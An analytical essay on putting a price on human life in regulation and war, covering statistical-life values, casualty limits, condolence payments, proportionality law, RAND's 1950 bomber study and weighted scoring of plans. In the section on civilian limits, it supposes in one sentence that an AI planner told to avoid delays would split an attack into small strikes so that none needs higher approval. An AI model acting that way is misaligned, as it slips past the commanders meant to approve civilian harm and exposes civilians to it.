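One objection is that this only renames the problem. If 100,000 people each run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, somebody will probably die, and a government that approves the risk knows it. The philosopher John Broome made this objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). If the government knew which citizen a project would kill, that person would usually refuse any sum of money. Broome saw no reason why money could compensate for the death merely because nobody yet knew who would die.

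Schelling's defenders can reply that the workers don't know the name either, and would rather have the $80 than the extra safety. A government that spent $50 million to save each of them would be spending their money in a way they wouldn't choose. This is a good argument for road safety, where much the same people pay for the crash barriers and drive past them, but it is much weaker for the port, where the people who save the money are not the people at risk.

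The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million per statistical life in analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen every year since because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. Other departments have borrowed it. In *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, Houser and Sunstein (2024) told economists at the Department of Homeland Security that their department was using DOT's figure, then $12.5 million. The Department of Health and Human Services bases its value on its own review of the research, and its *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026) updates that value to 2025 prices and incomes.

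The agencies use similar values for a statistical life. In 2021 dollars, Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi (2024), in *The Military VSL*, report $11.0 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), $11.6 million for the health department and $11.9 million for DOT.

### What the EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by reducing ozone and fine particles. It announced the change in a rule on gas turbines. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this a major break from precedent. The agency stopped multiplying the number of deaths avoided by a value per life, but it didn't publish a lower value or declare that a life was worth nothing.

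In the economic analysis published with the rule, the EPA (2026) gives uncertainty as the reason. It argues that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", because scientists are less sure how much harm these pollutants do at low levels. It also objects to using a national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution. This objection is reasonable because a ton released beside a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert.

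But the costs are uncertain too. In the same analysis, the agency acknowledges several sources of uncertainty in its cost estimates and says its figures for each affected turbine are probably too high. It still reports that the rule will save operators between $33.8 million and $87 million from 2025 to 2032, at one of its two discount rates. The health chapter lists premature death among the effects of fine particles but doesn't estimate the number of deaths or their dollar value. If the problem was false precision, the agency could have published a range for the health benefits, as it did for the savings. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also defends the older methods, which had been peer reviewed.

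The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, insisted in January that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. An opinion article, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), argues that later rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products proved him wrong, and that the agency no longer estimates lives saved. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) also reports that when the agency repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, it gave the savings in dollars but offered no comparable figure for health. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged that repeal in court in March.

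It may be hard to argue that the law requires the EPA to use a dollar figure. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, says in GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that the EPA has to consider both costs and benefits, but that no enforceable rule specifies how. He adds that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to price both.

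The port staff could make the same change to their summary, reporting that the slow plan costs $3 billion more and leaving out the deaths because casualty estimates are unreliable. Nobody would have put a price on a life, but a leader who saw a figure for the money and none for the deaths would probably choose the fast plan.

### A standard value for soldiers

The Defense Department has no standard value of a statistical life, although it regularly decides how much to spend on things like body armour. Kniesner and colleagues propose $11.8 million in 2021 dollars. They collected 1,025 estimates from 68 studies of wages and risk. They then selected the studies that used the US government's census of fatal accidents at work, which they consider the best data, and averaged the estimates that each study's researchers preferred.

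The individual estimates vary widely around the average. Among American studies that didn't use the census, the lowest 5 percent of estimates were below about −$5.6 million, which would mean that workers accept lower pay for jobs with a higher risk of death. Among studies from outside the United States, the highest 5 percent were above $72 million.

The proposed value comes from civilians, and soldiers may feel differently about danger. *The Military VSL* discusses a study by Greenberg and colleagues of about 430,000 soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist. Their choices implied a value of only $500,000 to $900,000. Patriotism could explain part of the gap, since a soldier who wants to serve needs less money to accept the risk. If so, using the lower figure to buy worse armour would mean the department was taking advantage of that loyalty.

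Kniesner and colleagues also calculate a value for each pay grade, using the records of more than 6,600 Americans who died in Iraq and Afghanistan. They multiply $11.8 million by basic pay and divide by average American income. A private on $19,488 a year is valued at $3.2 million and a brigadier general on $166,009 at $27.6 million. They recommend the single value for most decisions and suggest using the range only to check how much a result depends on the value chosen. A government that used the range to buy equipment could justify spending over eight times as much to protect a general as to protect a private from the same risk. Few politicians would want to defend that after the protests over the EPA's lower value for older people.

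Large risks are also a problem. Someone who pays $110 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would have to pay $1.1 million, at the same rate, to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, and most people don't have $1.1 million. Kniesner and colleagues say that the usual values hold until the risk reaches about 1 in 1,000, or 100 in 100,000, and that most soldiers face less than this. Deploying to Iraq or Afghanistan raised the average service member's risk by 45 in 100,000, nearly half the threshold. Navy SEALs who deployed there had an 800 in 100,000 chance of dying, which they describe as beginning to approach the threshold but is actually eight times higher than it.

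An assault on a port could be worse still. If 5,000 troops attacked and the staff expected 100 to die, each would face a 1 in 50 risk of death. Wage studies offer little evidence about a risk that large. People might pay less per unit of risk to avoid it, because they would run out of money, but they might demand far more to accept it.

A standard value of a statistical life is more useful for buying equipment. In their 2013 study, Kniesner and colleagues examined the American programmes that replaced lightly armoured vehicles. Moving to moderately armoured ones reduced infantry deaths at a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life saved, well below any of the official values. Moving from those to the most heavily armoured vehicles saved few or no additional lives, even though engineering tests had shown they were safer. The researchers suggest that troops took more risks in them or that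 the enemy adapted. The standard value helped show which purchase was worthwhile. The dispute was over how many lives the armour saved, and the choice was the same whether each life was valued at $8 million or $12 million.

### What tanks cost in the Second World War

The value of a statistical life comes from the choices of people at risk. Researchers can also use an army's actions to work out what it paid to keep its soldiers alive. *Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) does this for American divisions on the Western Front.

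An army can send more soldiers or more tanks to do the same job. Tanks cost more, but a mostly infantry force exposes more people to enemy fire. Researchers estimated how many fewer Americans died as a division became more tank-heavy, and how much the tanks added to its cost. Dividing the extra cost by the deaths avoided gives the price of saving one more life by adding tanks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that adding $100 million of tanks to an infantry division would save 250 soldiers, or one for every $400,000. An armoured division already has hundreds of tanks, so adding another $100 million of them might save only 25 soldiers, or one for every $4 million. An army that buys the tanks for the armoured division but not for the infantry division is acting as if a tank crew member's life were worth at least $4 million and an infantryman's less than $400,000.

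The comparison needed a lot of data, because armoured divisions also had harder tasks and often faced more enemy tanks. The researchers compiled records of all 144,534 deaths in American ground divisions during the war, along with the movements of units on both sides, details of 162 engagements and the cost of running each type of division. They tried to hold constant how difficult a division's task was, how heavily the army used it, and how well it did. As part of a wartime reorganisation, the army cut the standard armoured division in 1943 from 390 tanks to 263 and from 14,643 troops to 10,937, so the researchers could also compare divisions of the same type with different amounts of equipment.

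In 2009 dollars, their preferred estimates put the implied value of an infantryman's life between $0 and $0.5 million and that of an armoured soldier between $2 million and $6 million. Young men at the time valued their own lives at about $1 million to $2 million, judging by the risks they accepted for money. By that standard, the army spent too little to protect its infantry and slightly too much to protect its tank crews.

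Both figures depend on the assumption that the government acted as though it weighed the cost of tanks against the lives they saved, which it may not have done. Before the war, conservative senior officers and cuts by Congress had slowed the adoption of tanks, and planners in 1943 had no estimate of how many infantrymen another tank would save. A general could have valued his infantry highly and still refused tanks because he doubted they were much use in the mountains. The researchers describe their result as a cost per life saved, not as a measure of what soldiers thought their lives were worth. The result is more convincing evidence that the army could have saved infantrymen cheaply than that anyone placed a low value on their lives.

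### Limits on civilian deaths

None of these figures covers the people an army attacks or the civilians living near them. For civilians, air forces have used casualty limits, which are caps on expected deaths that a plan may exceed only with higher approval, or not at all.

Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all went ahead with approval. The number 30 therefore marked the point at which a politician had to take responsibility, not the most deaths that the government would accept.

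Limits also change from one campaign to the next. In 2016 *USA Today* reported that American commanders fighting Islamic State could now strike in certain areas even if they expected up to ten civilian deaths. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on Hamas, far more than was usual in earlier wars in Gaza. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. An AI planner trained on strikes from one of these campaigns would learn a different limit from a planner trained on the other.

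A limit of this kind doesn't depend on what the strike would achieve. Under a limit of 20, an officer could propose a strike expected to kill 19 people whether it would destroy a headquarters or a single truck, although the law might forbid the second. Since the limit applies to each strike, it also doesn't cap the total. Suppose all 300 expected deaths in the fast port plan were civilians, from 20 air strikes with 15 expected deaths each. No strike would need higher approval, but the same attack carried out as one large bombardment would need approval at the highest level. Staff in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the 20 strikes, and so would an AI planner told to avoid delays.

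### Payments to bereaved families

Armies also pay money after killing civilians. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, described the condolence payments American forces made in Iraq and Afghanistan. Commanders could normally pay up to $2,500 for a death. In its example, American forces hit a car and kill two members of a family. The family could receive at most $7,500: $2,500 for each death and $2,500 for the car.

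The army made the payments to express sympathy, not to admit fault. Their size reflected local custom and the wish to keep people from turning against American troops. Nobody concluded from the amounts that the army valued a car as much as a person. Britain's payments were similar. Action on Armed Violence, a research charity, calculated in 2021 that the Ministry of Defence had paid an average of about £2,380 for each of 289 Afghan civilian deaths.

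The payments come after the death, so they don't show what an army would have spent to prevent it. The family of an American service member who dies receives a $100,000 death gratuity, yet the armoured vehicles cost at least ten times that amount for each life they saved. If the port staff treated $2,500 as the value of a civilian life, sparing 100 civilians would be worth $250,000, and almost any military convenience would outweigh it.

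A payment scale could also tempt a government to think that paying settles the matter. A family might accept a sum as a sign of regret but be insulted if the same sum were offered as the price of their son's life.

### A legal test without a rate

The law of war requires commanders to compare civilian harm with military gain. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts that it must follow a rule of proportionality.

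To apply the rule, a commander estimates the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attack is likely to cause and the military advantage it is likely to bring, then decides whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. The decision is judged by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack may have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed 40 people, or unlawful even if it killed nobody.

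The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a bridge or an ammunition depot is worth. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced this problem when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It listed several questions that the principle leaves open, including what relative values to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to include in the totals, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to protect civilians. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to choose the same values, and suggested asking what a reasonable military commander would do.

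One of the committee's cases was the bombing of Serbia's state television station in Belgrade, which killed between 10 and 17 people. The committee decided that if the station was a legitimate target, the death toll was high but not clearly disproportionate. It didn't say how many deaths would have been too many.

The idea of a reasonable commander is less helpful when reasonable people give different answers. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) reports an experiment in which Statman and colleagues asked experts how many civilian deaths they would accept in hypothetical attacks. The experts' answers varied widely for the same attack, and the researchers concluded that civilians can't rely on expert judgment for protection.

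Some of that disagreement may come from the form of the question, which made a large difference to Bartels and Medin's students. Experts may also disagree about how useful it is to destroy a particular target, so they could give different limits even if they care equally about civilians. But an officer planning a real strike faces the same difficulties, usually with less time. Two lawful commanders could consider the same depot and the same block of flats and disagree about whether to strike.

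The treaty's vagueness has some advantages. A rate fixed in 1977 might have allowed more deaths than many people would now tolerate, and enemies could have planned around it. States that would never have agreed on a number could also sign a treaty that banned "excessive" harm, although each officer who approves a strike must then decide what number is excessive.

Saving $3 billion does not in itself count as a concrete and direct military advantage under the test, so a government couldn't use the saving to justify civilian deaths at the port that would otherwise be excessive. The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, but it doesn't set a price at which a precaution stops being feasible.

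### Borrowing a number for the port

The slow plan costs $30 million for each death it avoids, so if the staff took a number from one of these sources anyway, any value below that would favour the fast plan.

| Number | Purpose | Result at the port |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million per death (DOT) | Deciding what to spend on small risks to the American public | Fast plan |
| $11.8 million per death (proposed for the military) | Deciding what to spend on protecting soldiers | Fast plan |
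| $2 million to $6 million per death (armoured troops) | Describing what an army paid to save lives in an earlier war | Fast plan |
| $2,500 per death (condolence payment) | Expressing sympathy to a family | Fast plan |
| 30 civilian deaths | Deciding who must approve a strike | Depends on how the staff divide the attack into strikes |
| Proportionality | Forbidding excessive harm to civilians | Could rule out either plan, but can't rank two lawful ones |

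The fast plan comes out ahead at every dollar figure in the table, and at the $27.6 million for a brigadier general. This agreement among official sources is weaker support for the plan than a staff officer could make it seem. Regulators chose their values for risks that people run at work or on the road, while the soldiers at the port would face much larger risks under orders. Regulators also spend money to prevent deaths from accidents and pollution, whereas a government that attacks a port causes deaths itself, and many people think it should pay more to avoid those.

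A further problem is that the wage studies didn't include the residents of the port. Analysts usually adjust a value for income when they apply it to another country, as Kniesner and colleagues did for pay grades. If people in the port earned a twentieth of the average American income, the same formula would value each of them at $590,000, so 20 residents would count as much as one average American. The leader who said that every life matters has given no sign of accepting that ratio, and might not notice it in a plan that cited an official American figure.

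## The bomber study that gave aircrews no weight

The port staff might decide that every borrowed number is misleading and leave deaths out of the formula. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, did this in 1950 when they planned a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Their Air Force sponsors were furious, and ten years later RAND's economists were still arguing about what a planner should do when nobody has said how much a life counts.

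### Looking for the most damaging force

RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force-funded project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent in 1948. Warren Weaver, a member of its board, wanted numerical measures of what a weapon or tactic was worth, so that analysis could guide military decisions. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. Edwin Paxson led the study, called the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis. Banzhaf has reconstructed its history from RAND's archives and other scholars' work.

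Paxson's team had to choose a mix of bombs and bombers:

maximise damage, with total cost ≤ dollar budget and fissile material used ≤ stock

The budget covered buying, operating and maintaining the force. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The team used hundreds of equations to compare over 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. For each one, they simulated every encounter with the enemy as a game, drawing on imaginary air battles that RAND staged in a special room. They also included variables for fighters, logistics, procurement and land bases.

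The study's best plan was to send large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. Soviet defences would shoot down a great many, but enough would get through to do the intended damage.

An example with invented figures shows how the formula could lead there. Suppose the budget buys either 1,000 propeller planes or 250 jets, all with ten-man crews, and there is enough fissile material for 100 bombs. The Soviets shoot down 400 of the propeller planes, or 40 percent, so about 60 bombs arrive. They shoot down 125 of the jets, or half, so about 50 bombs arrive. The formula ranks the propeller planes higher because they deliver more bombs. It gives no weight to the 2,750 extra airmen who die to deliver those ten extra bombs. The propeller fleet includes 900 planes without bombs because there is still money for planes after the fissile material runs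 out.

Paxson's team also had three alternative models, which minimised the dollars spent, the tons of aircraft lost or the lives lost per unit of damage. In the example, the propeller force loses about 67 airmen for each bomb that arrives and the jet force loses 25, so minimising lives lost would favour the jets. RAND could evidently count dead airmen, but it had no rate at which to trade them for dollars or damage, so each alternative minimised one kind of loss and left the others out of the score.

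### Why the Air Force was furious

Many of the Air Force's senior officers had been pilots. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes a meeting in early 1945 at which General Henry Arnold told his top officers, all of them pilots, that they could no longer build the service on pilots. Five years later, officers like these received a plan that would send large numbers of airmen to be shot down, based on a formula that gave no weight to their deaths.

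The officers had other reasons to be angry. Some had always doubted that academics could contribute to military strategy. They also wanted the new turbojet bombers, and the study recommended propeller planes. We can't tell how much they would have minded the zero weight if the study had recommended jets.

A weight on lives alone might not have changed the result, because several other assumptions favoured propeller planes. The analysts based all the bombers in North America, although the Air Force planned to refuel at bases much closer to the Soviet Union. They also modelled only one strike, so a crew that came home had no further use. With a second strike, surviving crews would have had some military value even with no weight on their lives. The combat simulations were also doubtful, since they predicted kill ratios of 60 percent when 2 percent was closer to experience in the Second World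 War.

Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, blamed the decoys partly on the fixed stock of fissile material. With a large budget and few bombs, the money in the model could only go to planes that served little purpose except to be shot down. In a June 1950 memo, he argued that the limit made sense for a war next month, but that over several years the government could spend some of the budget on making more fissile material.

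The dispute was about the weight given to airmen's lives, and Banzhaf mentions nobody at RAND or in the Air Force who asked for a weight on the lives of Soviet civilians near the targets.

### A humbler RAND

RAND knew that it might not get to do another major study after its first. Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, rushed out a follow-up that only compared types of bomber. It adopted the Air Force's attack plan and allowed for more than one strike. These changes dealt with several of the complaints without anyone having to put a price on a pilot's life.

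Edward Barlow was meanwhile planning RAND's next big study, on air defence. His proposal shrank from about 100 pages full of mathematics to 16. In it he admitted that systems analysts tend to leave out whatever they can't yet measure. When RAND (1951) set out the study's assumptions the following March, it invited the Air Force to scrutinise them.

Some of the economists still worried about how people used systems analysis. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that it could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions for using it changed.

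Letting the customer check the assumptions would probably have exposed the missing bases and the single strike. It may not have produced a weight for lives, because an officer can correct a wrong flight range from experience but would have to make a moral judgment to correct a weight of zero on lives.

### Lives as a missing price

Hirshleifer saw the zero weight as an example of a problem economists already understood. A company can maximise profits because it buys and sells in dollars. A war planner has no market price for the damage done to an enemy, and no single way to add up lost dollars, planes and crews. The encyclopedia article *Economics of Defense* describes the same difficulty in valuing benefits, since there is no generally accepted value for a little more of any defence mission.

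Hirshleifer began with the cost of training. If replacing an airman costs $10,000, even a commander who cares nothing for him should spend up to $10,000 to keep him. But a commander might give up $15,000 of machinery to save the man. Hirshleifer proposed valuing the loss of a man at the most the commander would sacrifice to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound". He accepted that lives and dollars are in many respects incommensurable, but wrote that "unfortunately the planners must compare them".

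His argument is strongest against people who think they can avoid the comparison by leaving lives out. Paxson's team left lives out and still produced a plan that traded airmen for damage. The argument is less useful for finding the number, because it assumes the commander has a limit, and some commanders may not.

### Showing the frontier and then asking for the rate

In January 1951, Hirshleifer, Armen Alchian, Charles Hitch and three colleagues wrote a longer paper, *What is the Best System?* They agreed that an airman is worth more than the cost of his training, and that society will pay only so much to save him. In principle, then, each analysis has an appropriate exchange rate between lives and dollars, but they thought they would be on "very uncertain ground" if they tried to predict it.

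They suggested breaking the problem into smaller ones that analysts could solve without the rate. An analyst could fix the number of airmen lost at 500 and find the cheapest force that would do the job, then repeat this for 1,000 and 2,000. The results would trace the efficient frontier between dollars and lives. The Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, would then choose a point on it. Economists at RAND called this sub-optimisation, because each answer is the best available within its limit.

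Alchian and his colleagues noticed that the choice would reveal the rate. If one force costs $1 billion more than another and loses 2,500 fewer airmen, a general who picks it has accepted a price of $400,000 per life. They wanted to know such rates early, so that designers could use them to find the single most effective system. They called a bare frontier the weakest possible way to order the results, and said analysts should go further whenever they could. They conceded that they probably could not get the rate in advance for the bombers.

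They had a practical reason to want a rate for trading money against lives, because bomber designers make thousands of choices before any general sees a finished plan. Suppose that cockpit armour adds $40,000 to each plane and is likely to save one airman for every ten planes that have it, which works out to $400,000 per life. The designers can hardly take every such question to the Joint Chiefs, and without a rate they will follow habit or save the money. Every bomber on the frontier that the generals eventually see will then reflect the designers' own judgments about safety.

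### No general value of a life

Hitch had changed his emphasis by the time he and Roland McKean published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), a book on how to spend defence money efficiently. They returned to a choice between two bombing systems. One was cheaper, even after counting the cost of recruiting and training replacements, but the other was likely to lose fewer lives. Banzhaf quotes their two reasons for caring about the difference in lives lost. Heavy losses might damage morale, and "we are interested in lives for their own sake".

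They considered four possible sources for a price: past decisions, court awards, the income the dead would have earned, and the cost of saving lives in other ways. They thought any of these might help with a particular problem, but that none gave a valid measure of "the" value of human life. They recommended leaving the choice to decision-makers and suggested several ways to show them the frontier and the trade-offs along it.

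In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) argued that analysts have to clarify and define what they are maximising, and shouldn't expect an outside authority to do it for them. They can do this and still refuse to name a price. An analyst can help a general see that he cares about airmen as well as damage without telling him how much weight to give each.

### What the Air Force paid to save a pilot

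In his 1963 Harvard dissertation, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and student of Schelling's, tried to infer the Air Force's rate from its own decisions. He was mainly interested in what commanders would give up, but as a civilian comparison he mentioned some dams whose construction killed more people than flood control was expected to save. He reasoned that by building them, the authorities had judged the electricity and irrigation to be worth the lives.

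Carlson's first Air Force case concerned planes whose controls had lost their artificial "feel", which helps a pilot judge how hard he is steering. The manual told pilots when to eject and when to try to land. The Air Force expected this advice to save some pilots but lose more planes. Carlson calculated that the Air Force was giving up at least $270,000 of aircraft for each pilot saved.

His second case was an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force had first estimated that designing it would cost $80 million. Carlson allowed for cost overruns, maintenance and depreciation, and assumed that the capsule would save between one and three lives a year. His lower bound on what the Air Force was willing to pay to save a life ranged from $1.17 million to $9.0 million, depending on these assumptions.

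All these figures are lower bounds. Someone who pays $300 for a coat thinks it's worth at least $300, but might have paid $500. The Air Force had accepted these prices, and only a safety measure it rejected as too expensive could have shown the most it would pay. The two results are far apart but consistent, because an Air Force that valued a pilot at $10 million would have bought the capsule and written the same ejection rule.

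Even as lower bounds, these figures may not measure what Hirshleifer wanted. Carlson concluded that the cost of training a pilot easily justified the $270,000, so an Air Force with no concern for pilots as people could have given the same advice. He also thought the capsule might have been partly meant to show crews that their commanders valued them, which could raise morale. If so, some of the money paid for morale, and the minimum for the life alone is lower. And if the Air Force didn't expect the overruns when it approved the capsule, its decision doesn't show that it would have accepted the higher price.

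Carlson also asked whose values he had found. He pointed out that important decision-makers such as General Curtis LeMay had often been pilots and identified with the men they were protecting. In places he suggested that the Air Force might be overvaluing pilots, and that if so, someone higher in the government should review its decisions.

Carlson briefly considered the risks pilots accepted for extra pay. A pilot earned about $2,280 more a year for an added risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000. (Banzhaf prints these risks as percentage points, but his arithmetic treats them as probabilities.) Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, which is below the lowest figure for the capsule. Carlson didn't do this division. Banzhaf thinks Carlson saw the pilot as choosing a risk and the Air Force as choosing how many pilots would die, so that a price per life made sense only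 for the Air Force.

### Whether to stop at the options

The 1951 paper and Hitch and McKean's 1960 book disagree less than they first appear to. Hitch co-wrote both, and both left the final choice to the responsible officials. Alchian and his colleagues tied their rate to the circumstances of a particular analysis and never claimed it was a general value of life. The two works differ over whether analysts should try to find that rate and build it into the next design.

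Carlson's results help both sides. He showed that an outsider could get dollar figures from decisions the Air Force had already made, as Alchian and his colleagues had hoped. But the figures would be little help to a designer deciding whether to spend $2 million per life on a stronger cockpit. The ejection rule shows only that the Air Force would pay $270,000 per life. Under some of Carlson's assumptions, the capsule decision implies a value high enough to justify the cockpit, but under others it shows only that the Air Force would pay $1.17 million.

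Presenting options without choosing among them also has a drawback, because someone has to decide which options to work out. Paxson's team could have shown the generals a frontier running from cheap propeller planes to expensive jets, and the generals would probably have chosen jets. But they couldn't have chosen a bomber that flew from forward bases, because the team had left those bases out.

Suppose the leader at the port sees both plans and picks the slow one. Under the 1951 proposal, the staff would note that the leader will pay at least $30 million per life and use that figure to decide how much armour to put on the landing craft. Hitch and McKean would probably want the staff to go back with the prices of two or three kinds of landing craft and let the leader choose again.

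## How a plan implies a price, and when it does not

The staff could infer a price of at least $30 million per life from the leader's choice of the slow plan because the leader had only two plans to compare. With more plans, a choice can set both an upper and a lower bound on the price. A choice can also imply no price at all, even if the leader had good reasons for making it.

Suppose another operation has four possible plans. The staff score each plan's military gain in points and estimate its deaths, and the planner ranks the plans with this formula:

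score = gain − λ × expected deaths

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points of gain that one death cancels. The last three columns show the scores at three values of λ.

| Plan | Gain | Expected deaths | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 90 | 55 | −50 |
| D | 68 | 25 | 68 | 55.5 | 18 |

All four plans are on the efficient frontier, since every plan with more gain also has more deaths.

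### The range behind a choice

Suppose the leader picks B. Choosing C would have brought 10 more points and 40 more deaths, so the leader gave up a quarter of a point for each death avoided. Choosing A would have meant 20 fewer points and 20 fewer deaths, so the leader declined to give up one point for each death avoided. If the leader was using the formula, λ was between 0.25 and 1, because the formula picks C below 0.25 and A above 1.

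Leaving deaths out of the formula, as RAND's bomber study left out aircrews, is the same as setting λ to zero, and the formula then selects C, the plan with the most deaths.

The range also depends on which plans the leader saw. If the staff had never shown plan C to the leader, choosing B would imply only that λ was at most 1, and a leader who cared nothing about deaths would also have chosen B.

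It also matters whether the leader knew about the better alternatives. When the US Army shrank its armoured divisions in 1943, the cost of keeping one in the field for about 11 months fell from $5.14 billion to $2.93 billion in 2009 dollars. Rohlfs and colleagues found little increase in deaths. Planners probably hadn't realised earlier that a smaller division would do, so the extra $2.2 billion per division doesn't show that they would knowingly have paid that much to save very few soldiers. The money may also have bought something besides soldiers' lives, since one index of mission success fell after the change.

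### Replacing the weight with a limit

Suppose the leader refuses to discuss λ but says that no more than 25 people may die. Only A and D meet this limit, and the planner picks D because its gain is larger. If the leader raises the limit to 30, the planner switches to B, which adds 12 points for five more deaths. The shadow price of the limit is therefore 2.4 points per death. A leader who knows this and keeps the limit at 25 gives up 2.4 points for each death avoided, without having named a price.

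With λ at 2.4, the natural estimate for the leader, the formula scores A at 36, B and D at 8 each, and C at −78, so the planner picks A. No other value of λ would make it pick D either. Before deaths are counted, D has 12 fewer points than B, and it has five fewer deaths, so it beats B only if λ is above 2.4. Compared with A, it has eight more points and 15 more deaths, so it beats A only if λ is below about 0.53.

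The shadow price also depends on how far the limit moves. Raising it from 25 to 29 adds nothing, because no plan has between 26 and 29 deaths. Lowering it to 24 leaves only A, which loses eight points and avoids 15 deaths, or about 0.53 points per death avoided. Staff who report a shadow price should say which change in the limit they mean.

A leader might still have a good reason to choose D. Suppose an ally will withdraw its troops if more than 25 people die, and that losing those troops would cost 15 points. An economist would subtract this loss from the gains of B and C, lowering B to 65 points and C to 75. With a constant λ of 0.5, D then scores highest by half a point. The leader did have a single price, but the staff couldn't find it because they had left out the ally's withdrawal.

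But perhaps there is no ally, and the leader thinks more than 25 deaths is too many for this objective. To reproduce that judgment, the formula would need a weight that rises after the 25th death. With half a point for each of the first 25 deaths and three points for each death after that, D scores 55.5, A 55 and B 52.5. A critic could ask why the 26th person should count six times as much as the tenth. The leader could reply that the limit concerns how much killing this objective can justify and is not meant to value each person.

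### Why no weight picks D

On a graph with deaths along the bottom and gain up the side, all points with the same score at a given λ lie on a straight line with slope λ. To find the best plan, the planner moves this line up as far as it can go while still touching a plan. No plan then lies above the line, which mathematicians call a supporting line.

The line through A and B has a slope of 1 and reaches 75 points at 25 deaths. D has 68 points, seven below that line. Any straight line through D leaves A or B above it, so D has no supporting line. If the staff had scored D's gain at 76, D would have ranked first for any λ between 0.8 and about 1.07. Officers often score military gain by judgment, so an eight-point difference in their scoring could determine whether any single price fits the leader's choice.

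*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the two general results. The first is that if every consideration has a positive weight, the option with the best weighted score is always efficient, because an option that was better on one count and no worse on the others would have scored higher. The guarantee is weaker if a weight is zero. If λ were zero, for example, a plan with C's gain and 80 deaths would tie with C, although it kills ten more people for no extra gain.

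The second result is the converse, that every efficient option is the best one for some set of weights, but it holds only if the frontier has no dents. More exactly, for any two options and any point on the straight line between them, some available option must be at least as good as that point on every count. Mathematicians call this condition convexity. It holds when planners can blend options smoothly with steady or diminishing returns, for example by moving fuel between two units a litre at a time. It often fails when they have to choose between a few whole plans.

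Everett (1963), who was working on weapons evaluation at the Institute for Defense Analyses, showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that, whatever the options are, the best plan at a given λ also has the most gain of any plan with no more deaths. Since B is best at 0.5, no plan with 30 or fewer deaths can have more gain than B. But for a given limit on deaths, there may be no weight at which the best plan within that limit comes out best overall. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, pointed out that for many practical problems the weights don't exist.

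Brooks and Geoffrion also explained how randomising can fill in the dent. If the planner chooses B with a probability of three-quarters and A otherwise, it can expect 75 points and 25 deaths, which beats D. They would use this only where randomising has "a legitimate and acceptable interpretation". A leader with one operation to approve would have a three-in-four chance of exceeding the limit, and would have to tell bereaved families that the plan had been chosen by lot.

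The idea is easier to defend across many operations, and nobody has to draw lots. Choosing B for three similar operations and A for a fourth gives 300 points and 100 deaths. Choosing D for all four also gives 100 deaths but only 272 points. A leader who applies a limit of 25 deaths to each operation loses 28 points without reducing total deaths.

Dents also turn up in practical planning problems. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) criticises an earlier method that used weighted sums to plan routes. The developers of that method had admitted that it could miss a feasible path but said this hadn't been a problem in their experiments. The 2009 paper identifies dents in an existing test problem and warns that the frontier often also has sudden jumps. It mentions that other researchers had used a similar method to route groups of drones to reduce the risk of detection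 or interception. If the best route within a commander's risk limit lay in a dent, no setting of the weights would find it.

### Whether to state a limit or a weight

Engineers who train AI systems face a similar choice when a system has to meet a requirement. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that they should state a non-negotiable requirement as a limit. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, no weight on the restricted quantity gives the solution that just meets the limit. Any weight below 1 gives the same solution as having no limit, while any weight above 1 reduces the restricted quantity to zero and makes performance much worse.

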